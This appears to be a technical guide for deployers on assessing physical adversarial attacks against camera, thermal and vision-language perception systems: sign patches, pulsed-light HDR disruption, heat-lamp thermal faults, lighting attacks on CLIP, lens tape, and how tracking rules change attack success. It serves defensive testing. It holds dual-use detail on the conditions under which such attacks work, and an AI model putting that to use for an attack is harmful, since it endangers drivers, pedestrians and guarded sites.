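Many physical tests cover only a small part of the range of distances, angles and sizes that a deployer needs tested. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the adversarial pattern to a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it. They printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15° to either side. They cropped the photos and passed them to four classifiers, all of which had read the unaltered signs correctly under the same conditions. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases against the model it was designed for and in 43.3% to 51.7% against the other three. Success fell with distance and stayed about the same across the angles.

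The angle result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a 15° turn narrows the pattern by only about 3%. The distances are short even after allowing for the small prints. If a printed sign is 20 centimetres wide, photographing it from 1.5 metres is like photographing a 60-centimetre sign from 4.5 metres. The ring's width is about 4% of the image's, or 2.4 centimetres on the 60-centimetre sign. At 20 metres, the ring would be 2 pixels wide in the example camera's image and less than one after resizing. The attack might still work on a car that recognises signs late or uses a long lens, but Ji and colleagues did not test it at those ranges.

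In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which tests a defence for sign recognition, the furthest photograph was taken from 4.58 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports its strongest results at 1 to 1.5 metres. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports a much longer effective range of 10 to 100 metres for patches on vehicles. These distances depend on the print and camera used, so a deployer should convert them to pixels before comparing them with a site.

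The 2018 study *Seeing isn't Believing* filmed a real stop sign from 5 to 25 metres away, in 5-metre bands, at angles of 0°, 30°, 45° and 60°, on a sunny day and a cloudy one. Its hiding attack worked better from far away, with an average success rate of 89% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. It also worked better from the side, with 83% at 60° and 60% from straight ahead. The appearing attack, a 60-centimetre poster, was instead most reliable close up and near the front.

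The loss of detail at a distance can therefore help an attacker who wants to hide a sign, because there is less evidence of the sign to suppress. An attacker who wants the detector to see a false sign has to create that evidence, which requires enough pixels. The researchers also tested an unaltered stop sign and found that the detector recognised it nearly as well at wide angles as at narrow ones, so ordinary misses do not explain the 83%.

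*ShapeShifter*, from the same year (2018), seems to contradict this. Researchers photographed its altered stop signs from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. One design made the detector report a person from 13 of them, but all three strong designs failed at 60°. The paper attributes these failures to the design process, which had not simulated the distortion at such an angle. The pattern in *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (2024), which sits below the sign instead of on it, stopped working at about 50°. Steep angles may therefore defeat attacks that were not designed for them, but deployers should not rely on this against an attacker who plans for such angles.

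Every grid of test positions also needs the same photographs without the pattern. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) was an early argument that changes of distance and angle defeat printed attacks. In its tests, the detector found both the normal and the altered signs at 0.5 metres and neither at 1.5 metres, so the result at 1.5 metres is not evidence about the attack. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, avoided this problem by photographing a number plate with and without their pattern over the same grid, in steps of 5 feet.

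Even results from a full grid may not carry over to another system. When Wang and colleagues filmed the 2018 study's hiding attack for their own tests, the detector still found the sign in most frames at 15 to 20 metres, although the original results suggest that it should usually have missed the sign at that range. The print, the camera and the road had all changed, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

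The distance at which an attack works can depend heavily on the detector. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports results for one poster, designed to pass for a stop sign and filmed straight on in sunshine, against seven detectors. Within 5 metres, all seven reported a stop sign in every frame. At 25 to 30 metres, YOLO v4 reported one in 17% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 100%. The range of conditions in which an attack works therefore depends on the combination of patch, camera and model, and the deployer has to measure it again after changing the camera or the model.

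### Laying the envelope over a path

A success rate averaged over a whole grid gives equal weight to positions that objects pass through every day and positions they never reach. To correct for this, an evaluator can draw the objects' path on the site plan, calculate the distance and angle at regular points along it, and look up each point in the measured envelope.

Suppose a camera at the guarded yard stands on a post 4 metres high, 3 metres to the side of the entrance lane. It has the same lens as before and is aimed to keep an approaching car in view from 20 to 3 metres away, measured along the lane. The car carries a 0.3-metre patch on its front, 1 metre above the ground.

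| Distance left along the lane | Distance from camera to patch | Viewing angle | Pixels across | Pixels after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20.4 m | 12° | 24 | 8 |
| 10 m | 10.9 m | 23° | 42 | 14 |
| 5 m | 6.6 m | 40° | 58 | 19 |
| 3 m | 5.2 m | 55° | 55 | 18 |

As the car approaches, the patch widens in the picture until the car is about 4 metres from the post, where the viewing angle reaches 45°. It then narrows because the wider angle reduces its apparent width more than the shorter distance increases it.

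Suppose tests with this camera and detector show that the patch hides the car at up to 12 metres from the camera and at angles below 45°. On this path, the car enters this envelope with 11.2 metres left and leaves it with 4.2 metres left. At 5 metres per second (18 km/h), it spends 1.4 seconds inside. A camera that takes ten frames a second gets about 18 frames of the car before the patch starts to work, 14 in which it hides the car, and two or three after it stops working. If the car has to wait at a barrier with 6 metres left, it stays inside the envelope and the number of hidden frames grows with the wait, even though the patch is the same.

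The same drawing shows which published results can be ignored for a given road. A car on a straight road that passes 3 metres to the side of a sign reaches a viewing angle of 60° only in the last 2 metres. To reach that angle from 20 metres away, it would have to pass about 17 metres to the side. Much of the 83% average for hiding attacks at 60° therefore comes from positions that this car never occupies, though a car approaching from a side road might.

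Where on the path an attack works can matter more than how well it works on average. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports ten simulated runs in which its new poster made the car stop every time, while the poster from the 2018 study never did. The older poster worked only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision, whereas the new one worked from 30 metres.

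It is still worth driving the path as well as calculating the attack's success along it, because the results can differ. When the researchers who produced the 2018 grid drove past the sign at 30 km/h, the hiding attack succeeded in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads. Their grid suggests that it should do better at a crossroads, where a turning car sees the sign from wider angles. Estimates between tested points can also be unreliable. In laboratory tests with cardboard figures at 2 to 9 metres, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that patches generally weakened with distance, but their effect sometimes rose sharply from one distance to the next. Where a path crosses a gap in the grid, the assessor should test there or assume that the attack works.

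## Accounting for light, weather and camera hardware

An operational envelope measured on a clear afternoon may not hold at night, even with the same camera, patch and path, because the camera lengthens its exposure in the dark and may switch to infrared. The assessor has to choose which light and weather to test in, and record the camera's settings for each test, because many change automatically with the light.

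### What a condition does to the attack and to the camera

Fog, darkness or a dirty lens can weaken the attacker's pattern, but they can also weaken normal recognition, and some conditions are themselves the attack. The attack gain, which is the increase in the failure rate caused by the attack, can therefore be misleading on its own. Suppose a gate camera misses 5% of cars in dry weather without a patch and 40% with one, a gain of 35 percentage points. In fog it misses 50% without the patch and 70% with it, a gain of 20 points. A car with a patch gets past the camera far more often in fog, even though the smaller gain could suggest that fog protects the site. The results for every condition should include both failure rates.

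| Condition | Effect on a printed pattern | Effect on normal recognition | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | Noise hides fine detail, and night mode may remove colour | Dim objects score lower | Choosing the hour, or adding light to a dark scene |
| Motion blur | Smears fine detail first | Smears small or fast objects | Disturbing the camera's stabiliser |
| Strong backlight | The pattern falls into shadow | So does the object | Shining a light at the lens so that the camera cuts its exposure |
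| Compression | Loses fine detail, especially in colour | Small, distant objects suffer most | Little, without access to the settings |
| Rain and fog | Lower contrast; a wet print may darken or warp | Lower contrast; drops distort the view | Waiting for bad weather |
| Dirt on the lens | Hides or blurs it in one part of the picture | The same | Smearing or scratching the cover |

Attacks should be tested separately in night mode, because many security cameras switch to black-and-white infrared after dark and light the scene with their own lamps. Inks that contrast strongly in daylight can look alike in infrared, so a patch that works by day may be nearly blank at night, depending on the ink. A reflective number plate complicates matters further because it sends the camera's own light straight back.

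Moderate motion blur tends to hurt an adversarial patch more than the car it is attached to. The camera from the previous section has a focal length of 1,663 pixels. If a car crosses its view 10 metres away at 5 metres per second, the car moves 0.1 metres during a 1/50-second exposure, which smears its image by about 17 pixels (1,663 × 0.1 ÷ 10). A 0.3-metre patch is only 50 pixels wide at that distance, so it loses most of its detail, while the car is hundreds of pixels long and stays recognisable. At 1/1,000 second the smear is less than a pixel, so a deployer who shortens the exposure to get sharper pictures also gives the detector a sharper patch. A car driving straight at the camera blurs much less than one crossing its view.

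Fog reduces the contrast of a car and of the adversarial patch on it by the same proportion. By a standard approximation, the share of contrast that remains is e^(−3.9 × distance ÷ visibility), so with 100 metres of visibility, a car and patch 20 metres away keep about 46% of their contrast. The patch still covers the same number of pixels. Whether it works depends on which is lost first, the detector's ability to recognise the car or the patch's ability to prevent that, and the formula can't predict this.

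Measurements of printed attacks in real rain or fog are scarce. The 2018 stop-sign tests covered a sunny day and a cloudy day, a wider range of weather than most tests cover. Simulating weather is easier, but simulations often omit wet paper and drops on the lens cover. Hamon and Junklewitz's lowest success rates came from simulated changes in light combined with other errors, so those rates don't isolate the effect of light.

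The evidence on compression is also weak, because researchers who film a patch usually record compressed video, so their results mix the effect of compression with those of distance, printing and other conditions. Video formats commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so a patch 24 pixels wide may have only 12 colour samples across. A pattern that depends on fine colour differences should therefore suffer more than a black-and-white one, but the assessor has to test this by running the detector on the same scene at several compression settings.

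A good test design exists, at least for normal recognition. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a paper on the 2026 protocol of Europe's car-safety rating programme, sets out trials of a production-grade camera and radar in standard positions on a vehicle. The testers compare what the sensors detect with the true positions of objects, first in standard scenarios and then with changes such as night or a cluttered background. These trials don't include an attacker, but testers could use the same design to measure attack gain by adding a patch to half the runs.

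Degraded images can also impair vision systems without an adversarial pattern. In *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), researchers applied blur, including the motion blur that a disturbed camera stabiliser would cause, to five systems that combine camera and radar. All five performed worse as the blur increased, so they still depended on clear images despite having radar.

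### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A camera that faces a dark yard with a bright street behind it cannot record both well in one exposure. High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras therefore take several. A short exposure keeps the detail in the street, a long one collects enough light from the yard, and the image processor merges them. The exposure times can differ by a factor of 1,000, as in one published sensor design with a long exposure of 43 milliseconds and a short one of 0.043 milliseconds.

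A common method for merging several exposures divides each pixel value by its exposure time to estimate the brightness of that point in the scene, then takes a weighted average of the estimates. Tone mapping then compresses the result into the range that a screen or a detector can use. This assumes that the light stays the same across exposures. Suppose three equally weighted exposures each give a wall a brightness of 10. If a flash raises one estimate to 70, the average becomes 30, and tone mapping may darken the picture as though the scene were three times as bright. If the flash instead overloads that exposure, the software may discard it, leaving only exposures too short to show the shadows.

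In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) caused this on purpose with a pulsed flashlight. They didn't need to touch the camera or know how it merges exposures. They tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the flashlight 2 metres away at lens height, and a driving camera outdoors. Indoors, they also filmed each scene under a steady light of matched brightness and under irregular flashing, to separate the effect of the timing from the brightness of the light. The table gives the share of frames at least 80% darker than the matching frame under each comparison light.

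| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with irregular flashing | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Picture collapses intermittently |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | Collapses at times, but only against irregular flashing |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR merging | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
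| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Much brighter than under steady light |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% | Much brighter than under steady light |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% | Loses contrast around the target |

These percentages make the darkening look much larger than it was, because the comparison lights had themselves brightened the scene. In one comparison with the Wyze camera, a home security product, the median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. A frame 80% darker than 68.2 has a brightness of about 14, which is still lighter than the ordinary night picture. Much of the "extreme darkening" therefore only returns the picture to roughly what it would have been with the flashlight off. A bright lamp would normally brighten the picture, so this is still good evidence that timing matters.

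The Wyze camera turned on its automatic spotlight or infrared mode, as it does when visibility is poor, in all 10 trials with pulsed light. It did neither in the 10 trials with steady light or the 10 with irregular flashing. The camera without HDR merging also produced frames at least 50% darker, in 27.0% and 30.3% of cases, so merging cannot explain all of the disturbance.

Distance and surrounding light both reduced the flashlight's effect. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60.6 units at 2 metres to 12.6 at 8 metres. It was 60.4 in complete darkness, but −6.1 at 27.3 lux (a dimly lit room) and −4.5 at 239 lux. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed under about 8% in daytime. However, the median is a poor measure of how often the picture collapses, since the iPhone's median brightness rose relative to steady light even while half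 its frames went dark. These measurements therefore don't establish how often the picture still collapses in a lit scene, or whether a street lamp is enough protection.

For the outdoor test, Domeke and colleagues used a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car with the flashlight 3 metres ahead. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames, although its median brightness more than tripled. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian only became brighter, with glare nearby. OpenPilot's screen normally displayed a green path, or a red one when something blocked the way, but it displayed neither during the pulses. The team did not observe the software's internal detections or plans. They compared these trials only with the flashlight switched off, so a steady beam into the camera from the same distance might have had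 the same effect.

The attack should not carry over directly to cameras that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment, using different pixels or parts of a pixel. A data sheet that lists only "HDR" doesn't show which design the camera uses. Software that merges exposures could also check them against one another. The team's prototype did this and removed the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night cases, but the test was easy because the corruption was always in the long exposure.

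### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras are fitted to see in the dark, since they record the infrared radiation that objects give off, but they have weaknesses of their own. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed an ordinary reptile heat lamp in view of three thermal cameras used on vehicles and drones (the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the XK-C130). The lamp reached 240°C and gave off heat that a driver would not see. They found a fault in each of three processing stages that come before a detector receives the image.

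| Stage | What the heat source causes | How long it lasts | Outdoor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | A reflected "ghost" of the source on the opposite side of the picture | While the source is in the right position | Boson, standing still at night, 1 to 2 m away: false pedestrian in 61% to 100% of images, depending on detector and distance |
| Calibration | A mark where the source used to be, which detectors report as a pedestrian | Until the next calibration, usually minutes | At 40 km/h: false pedestrian in at least 91.8% (T2S), 83.6% (XK-C130) and 55.1% (Boson) of cases |
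| Contrast adjustment | Real pedestrians fade into the background | While the source is in view | At 40 km/h: pedestrian missed in 100% of Boson images, 93% to 100% with the T2S and 43% to 78% with the XK-C130 |

The contrast stage converts raw readings, which may run from 0 to 16,000 or more, into the 256 levels of an ordinary image. Thermal cameras normally do this unevenly, giving extra levels to the temperatures where detail is scarce. A common method, plateau equalisation, cuts off the peaks in the distribution of readings above a set limit and redistributes them. If no peak reaches the limit, nothing gets redistributed and the conversion becomes a straight line:

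output = α × (reading − lowest reading) ÷ (highest reading − lowest reading) × 255

For the T2S, α was 0.83. Suppose the lowest reading is 6,000, a pedestrian reads 7,250 and the warmest object reads 7,500. The pedestrian then has a brightness of 176 in the image, which is bright against the background. If a lamp anywhere in the picture raises the highest reading to 16,000, the pedestrian's brightness drops to 26, although the pedestrian's own reading is unchanged. In measurements with the T2S, a pedestrian's brightness fell by 91% with the lamp 2 metres from the camera and by 50% with it 20 metres away.

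How often a real thermal camera uses the vulnerable straight-line conversion depends on its limit setting. Bhupathiraju and colleagues checked three public collections of thermal images against a limit of 2,500 and found that 19%, 35% and 61% of scenes fell below it. With a limit of 3,500, the shares rose to 32%, 56% and 70%. For the night-time crossing test, the team set the Boson's limit high enough to produce the straight-line conversion, so the 100% failure rate applies to vulnerable scenes and doesn't measure how common they are. Two other contrast methods were also vulnerable when the team edited the lamp's effect into recorded images. Detectors missed 66% to 81% of pedestrians with one method and 72% to 87% with the other.

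The calibration fault is unusual because its effect outlasts the attack. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so the camera recalculates a correction for each pixel every few minutes. If a hot object is in view during that calculation, the correction treats some of its heat as drift. The camera keeps subtracting that heat after the object has gone, which leaves a dark shape in the image. At night, 5 seconds of exposure was enough for the T2S, and detectors reported a pedestrian in every image about 25 seconds after calibration. The XK-C130 needed 21 seconds and the Boson needed 60, with a 90% success rate on the Boson about two minutes later. By day the exposures rose to 12, 46 and 83 seconds, and the success rate on the Boson fell to 73%.

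These exposures took place at half a metre for two of the cameras and at 3 metres, with a larger lamp, for the Boson. At those distances, the attack is more practical against a car standing at a traffic light or in a car park than against one in moving traffic. Larger hot surfaces could work from further away. The sun or a motorcycle's exhaust can leave similar marks by accident, so a site test should also look for marks when no attacker is present.

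Visible light made little difference to the contrast fault, which was as severe at about 5,000 lux as at night. But average scene temperatures covered only a narrow, warm range, from 26 to 28°C at night and 31 to 33°C by day. The results are therefore weak evidence of how severe the fault would be on a freezing night, when a pedestrian stands out far more.

Adding an ordinary camera helped more against some faults than others. The team edited the faults into only the thermal half of paired images. Calibration marks then produced false pedestrians in up to 56.4% and 69.7% of cases on the two combined systems, lower than on thermal images alone. Lens ghosts still succeeded in up to 98.0% and 91.1%. One of the systems favors thermal detail on the assumption that the visible image is poor in the dark, so a false thermal shape gets more weight when the other camera is least able to correct it.

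### Light aimed at an object or into the lens

An attacker can use a coloured spot of light as a patch that leaves no physical trace. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes an earlier form, in which the attacker projects a pattern into the camera itself and uses lens flare and automatic exposure to create a false object or alter a real one. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) reports that even a fixed laser beam can lower recognition accuracy and disrupt how a vehicle combines data from its camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The researchers' detector for such beams was over 90% accurate on a small computer. If that figure applies to single frames, the detector could still be wrong about once a second with a camera running at ten frames a second.

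In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (April 2026), Zhao, Hu and colleagues extended this work to vision-language models, which connect pictures with text and can describe a scene or answer questions about it. They added a triangle of coloured light to 300 photographs and searched for the position, shape and colour that most suppressed the right answer. They used four versions of CLIP, a model that picks the best-fitting label for a picture, here from 80 labels.

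| Model | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, best earlier light attack | Accuracy, triangle of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 11% |

The altered pictures also misled captioning models, which the attack had not targeted. Caption scores fell by about 28% for OpenFlamingo and about 15% for the larger LLaVA-1.6.

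All of these figures come from edited photographs, which gave the attacker an advantage. The triangle was half transparent and could be any colour, including dark ones that would darken the picture beneath, but a lamp can only add light. The lamp also competes with existing light, so a spot that stands out in a dim corridor may be invisible on a sunlit wall. Zhao and colleagues built a physical version with a flashlight and coloured sheets, restricted the search to colours they had measured through the target camera, and report that the attack still worked. For a site test, the useful measurement is the brightness of the spot against its surroundings at the hours when an attacker could be there.

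### Material placed over the sensor

*Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* (Calipari, Kühr et al., 2026), presented at the VehicleSec symposium in August, describes a sensor-covering attack. The attack depends less on the weather than on who can reach the car, because the attacker has to put a particular tape over the camera or lidar (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). Both sensors are on the outside of the vehicle, and Laskov doubts that many owners check them for tape.

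An attacker needs a ladder to tamper with the lens of a camera on a 4-metre post, but can spend several minutes undisturbed at the lens of a camera on a parked car. Black paint would probably trigger a fault warning, whereas a transparent covering may leave an image that the software doesn't flag. A scratch on the cover can be even harder to notice, because it may produce a streak only when a small bright light shines through it. Such streaks can also cause errors in stereo depth.

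How long a covering stays on a lens depends on how often the lens is inspected. If staff check the lenses every Monday, tape applied at a random time stays on for three and a half days on average. There is little sign so far that anyone tapes over lenses outside research. The keynote abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) describes confirmed vehicle security incidents as still largely limited to theft and engine-chip tuning. Tape on a sensor might go unreported, though, if the owner just peels it off.

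### What to record before testing

The deployer should record the following for the camera as installed, and again whenever an update or repair changes it. For automatic settings, the deployer should give a range instead of a single value.

- **Camera and software:** model, firmware version, lens or zoom position, resolution, frame rate, and any resizing before the detector.
- **Exposure:** automatic or fixed, with the longest and shortest exposure times and the maximum gain (electronic brightening).
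- **HDR:** on or off, and whether the camera takes its exposures one after another or all at once.
- **Night mode:** the light level at which the camera switches, and whether it has infrared lamps or a spotlight.
- **Image processing:** compression format and bit rate, noise reduction, sharpening and stabilisation, and whether the detector gets the picture before or after compression.
- **Thermal cameras:** contrast method, plateau limit, time between calibrations and time since the last one.
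- **Lens cover:** condition, date of the last cleaning, height above the ground and who can reach it.

The surroundings need the same treatment, over the hours and seasons in which the system has to work:

- **Light:** lux at the camera and at the object. An outdoor gate might range from 5 lux at night to 50,000 at midday, while a factory with controlled lighting may need only one value.
- **Glare:** the sun's position, headlights, and any lamp in view that flickers.
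- **Weather:** visibility in metres, rainfall, and whether the road, the object and the print are wet.
- **Motion:** the object's speed across the picture, and any vibration of the camera mount.
- **Heat:** air temperature, the temperature of the background, and hot objects in a thermal camera's view.

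## Working out whether misread frames lead to a wrong decision

The operational envelope shows a failure rate for each stretch of the path, but a gate or a car acts on a result that its software builds from many frames. At the guarded yard, the camera takes about 34 frames of the approaching car, and the patch hides the car in 14 of them, between 11.2 and 4.2 metres along the lane. The effect of this frame-level success rate of about 41% depends on how the software uses the frames. If the software records a vehicle at the first detection and keeps it on record until it leaves the picture, the patch fails because it does not hide the car in the first 18 frames. If the software checks only a short zone around the barrier, from 8 to 5 metres, the patch hides the car in every frame checked and no alert reaches the guard.

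### From detections to a decision

A tracker links detections across frames by predicting where each known object should appear next, often assuming a steady speed, and looking for a matching detection there. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two settings that largely determine how a tracker handles detection errors. The hit count is the number of frames in which the detector must keep finding an object before the tracker opens a record for it, which filters out brief false detections. The reserved age is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps a record with no matching detection, so that it doesn't lose an object after a brief miss. For video at 30 frames a second, the paper cites recommended values of 6 frames for the hit count and 60 for the reserved age.

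To erase an object that the tracker already holds, an attacker must therefore prevent its detection in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues calculate that the attack would have to succeed in over 98% of frames (59 ÷ 60), a rate no attack had reached at the time. Even that rate might not be enough, because if frames were independent, an attack that works in 59 frames out of 60 would succeed throughout a given run of 60 only about 36% of the time.

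The attacker's job is much easier before the tracker has opened a record of the sign. If opening one takes six detections in a row, a single miss in every six frames prevents it. The same patch might fail on a long straight road, where the car detects the sign before the patch takes effect, and succeed just after a bend, where the sign first comes into view within the patch's working range.

### The rule for independent chances

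Suppose the software has m chances to detect a sign. At each one, the attack causes the error it wants with probability f, and no chance affects another. If the software remembers a sign after a single detection, a hiding attack has to succeed every time, so the probabilities multiply:

hiding succeeds with probability f^m

An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, which has probability (1 − f)^m. Therefore:

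appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m

With five chances, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it throughout the approach 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An attack that creates a false sign 20% of the time at each chance gets it into the memory 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The gap between the two kinds of attack is widest when f is 0.5. In their 2024 study of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues considered two to five chances and found that the gap can reach 93.8 percentage points. This happens with five chances, when attacks that create a sign succeed 96.9% of the time and attacks that hide one succeed 3.1% of the time.

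The attack's success rate is different if the software needs more than one detection. The table shows the rate under three rules, again with five independent chances.

| Detections needed to report an object | Hiding, f = 0.9 | Hiding, f = 0.2 | Appearing, f = 0.9 | Appearing, f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 59% | 0.03% | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| Three of five | 99% | 6% | 99% | 6% |
| All five | Over 99.9% | 67% | 59% | 0.03% |

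Requiring more detections before accepting an object makes false objects harder to create but real ones easier to hide. A majority vote treats both kinds of attack alike, stopping most weak attacks but nearly always failing against one that works in most frames. The assessor should ask the vendor which rule the product uses and which part of the path it applies to, because the same frame-level result can leave a site safe under one rule and unsafe under another.

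### Frames that fail together

Consecutive frames are not independent, because they share the same print, camera and light. At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, a car moves less than half a metre between frames, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. Assuming independence can therefore give badly wrong estimates. If a patch hides a sign in 99% of frames, and frames were independent, it would hide the sign in every frame of only 22% of five-second approaches (0.99¹⁵⁰). If the frames where the patch fails all fell in one approach out of a hundred, the true figure would be 99%.

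It is better to divide the path into decision segments, each a stretch that gives the software one real chance to register the object. Whether or not these segments depend on one another, an attack that hides a sign cannot succeed more often overall than it does in its worst segment, because it must hide the sign in all of them. An appearing attack needs to work in only one segment, so it succeeds at least as often overall as it does in its best segment.

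In the example with five chances, complete dependence would raise the hiding rate from 59% to 90% and lower the appearing rate from 67% to 20%. The true rates usually lie between these values and those calculated by assuming independence. Measuring them requires counting outcomes over whole approaches, because frame averages do not show how the errors cluster.

The order of the errors also affects the decision. Suppose a patch hides a sign in five frames out of ten, and the software needs three detections in a row to report it. If the patch works in every other frame, the software never reports the sign. If it works only in the last five, the software reports the sign at the third frame.

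Tracking helps little when the detector keeps failing. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, combined four trackers with two detectors in a driving simulator and slightly altered the camera images for 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps. With the YOLOv3 detector, a standard score that combines detection and tracking fell from 53–56% to 15–17%, whichever tracker they used. With YOLOv4 it fell to 25–27%. The attack made the detectors report many false objects, and in the worst case the system made nearly nine errors for every real object. The trackers coped well in the first few frames, when false objects were still rare. The experiment is good evidence of how trackers perform when the detector is persistently wrong. But the attacker changes the image inside the system, so the experiment doesn't show that a printed patch could cause errors on that scale.

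### Ninety drives past a sign

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of finished products, published in 2024 and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four car models that account for at least 33.2% of the commercial traffic-sign systems sold in the United States in 2023. They attacked stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs with three published methods: RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues; the method from the 2018 stop-sign study; and a 2022 method called FTE. Since they had no access to the cars' own vision models, they designed the patterns on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

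The team tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern in three drives at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons with 25,000 to 30,000 lux of light. The attack succeeded in all three drives for two combinations and in none for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67% (6 of 90 drives), compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

The two averages measure different things because the original papers reported attacks on academic models, while the new test used a complete product and counted drives past a sign. The drop therefore reflects both the difficulty of fooling an unfamiliar model and the effect of how the car uses its detections.

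The successes were also too concentrated to be luck. If every drive had the same independent chance of success, the probability of all six successes coming from just two combinations would be less than one in a million. A pattern's result on a given car was evidently consistent from run to run, although three runs are too few to say how reliable it is.

### A memory tied to place

Wang and colleagues proposed spatial memorization as a major reason for the low success rate. To test for it, a tester lets the car detect a sign, removes the sign and watches the dashboard. If the display keeps showing the sign while the car stands still, and clears it only after the car has passed the sign's position, the memory depends on place and not on a timer. In their memory experiment, cars C2, C3 and C4 showed spatial memorization, and C1 did not.

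The team then devised two system-level measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They apply the rule for independent chances but allow the attack to have a different success rate in each segment of the approach, from f₁ to fₘ:

SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

When the team recalculated RP2's results, its average frame-level success rate was 56.8%, but its SysHA was only 6.6%. The number of chances the car has to detect a sign depends on its speed and on how quickly its software stores the sign in memory. Outsiders can only guess the storage time, so the SysHA figure is an average over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

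The drop is so large because an ordinary average lets a good segment make up for a bad one, while a single bad segment is enough to ruin a hiding attack. For example, a hypothetical attack might hide a sign 95% of the time in the first third of the approach, 65% in the middle third and 10% in the last. Its average is 57%, but it hides the sign throughout only 6.2% of the time (0.95 × 0.65 × 0.10). An attack with a steady 56.8% success rate in each of five segments would hide the sign throughout about as often, 5.9% of the time.

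These two attacks would still pose different risks. If success in one segment makes success in the next more likely, the steady attack could hide the sign in up to 56.8% of approaches. The uneven attack could never hide it in more than 10%. An assessor who receives only a SysHA figure should ask for the success rate in each segment.

The 6.6% happens to be close to the 6.67% from the road test, but neither figure confirms the other, because the first is calculated for one attack method and the second comes from counting drives with three attack methods.

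### How much the memory explains

Spatial memorization could account for the full size of the drop, but it doesn't fit the distribution of the successes. An attack with a 51.6% chance of working at each of four independent attempts would work at all four 7.1% of the time, close to the measured 6.67%. But under this explanation, the few successes would be scattered over many combinations, and the measured ones were concentrated in two.

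The results for individual cars fit that explanation even less well. C1 showed no spatial memorization, so it should have been the easiest car to fool, yet every attack on it failed. Both successful combinations were on a car that had spatial memorization. For an attack to succeed in all three runs on that car, the detector must have missed the sign almost continuously during a slow approach. The most likely explanation is that most of the patterns didn't transfer to most of the cars' detectors, and that spatial memorization stopped the attacks that transferred only partly.

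C1 is a single car, though, and may differ from the others in ways unrelated to memory. Scoring could also make the comparison less clear, because if one brief display of the sign on the dashboard counts as a failed attack, the pattern has to work throughout the approach even on a car with no memory. Frame-by-frame detections from inside a commercial system would separate the effects of memory and scoring, but a carmaker or its supplier would have to provide them.

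The low speed probably also made hiding the sign harder. A car takes about 11 seconds to cover 25 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 2 seconds at 30 mph, so its camera captures six times as many frames of the sign. If the car had five independent chances to detect the sign at 30 mph, it would have 30 at 5 mph. An attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would then have an overall success rate of 59% at 30 mph but 4% at 5 mph. Dependence between frames would make the difference smaller. Still, for a car with spatial memorization, the test is likely to underestimate how often a hiding attack would work at normal road speed, unless the pattern has no effect on the car's detector at any speed.

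### False signs on commercial cars

Appearing attacks have had much higher success rates. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, from November 2025, reports a 97% success rate on two commercial cars for an attack method called DiffSign. The paper shares two authors with the four-car test.

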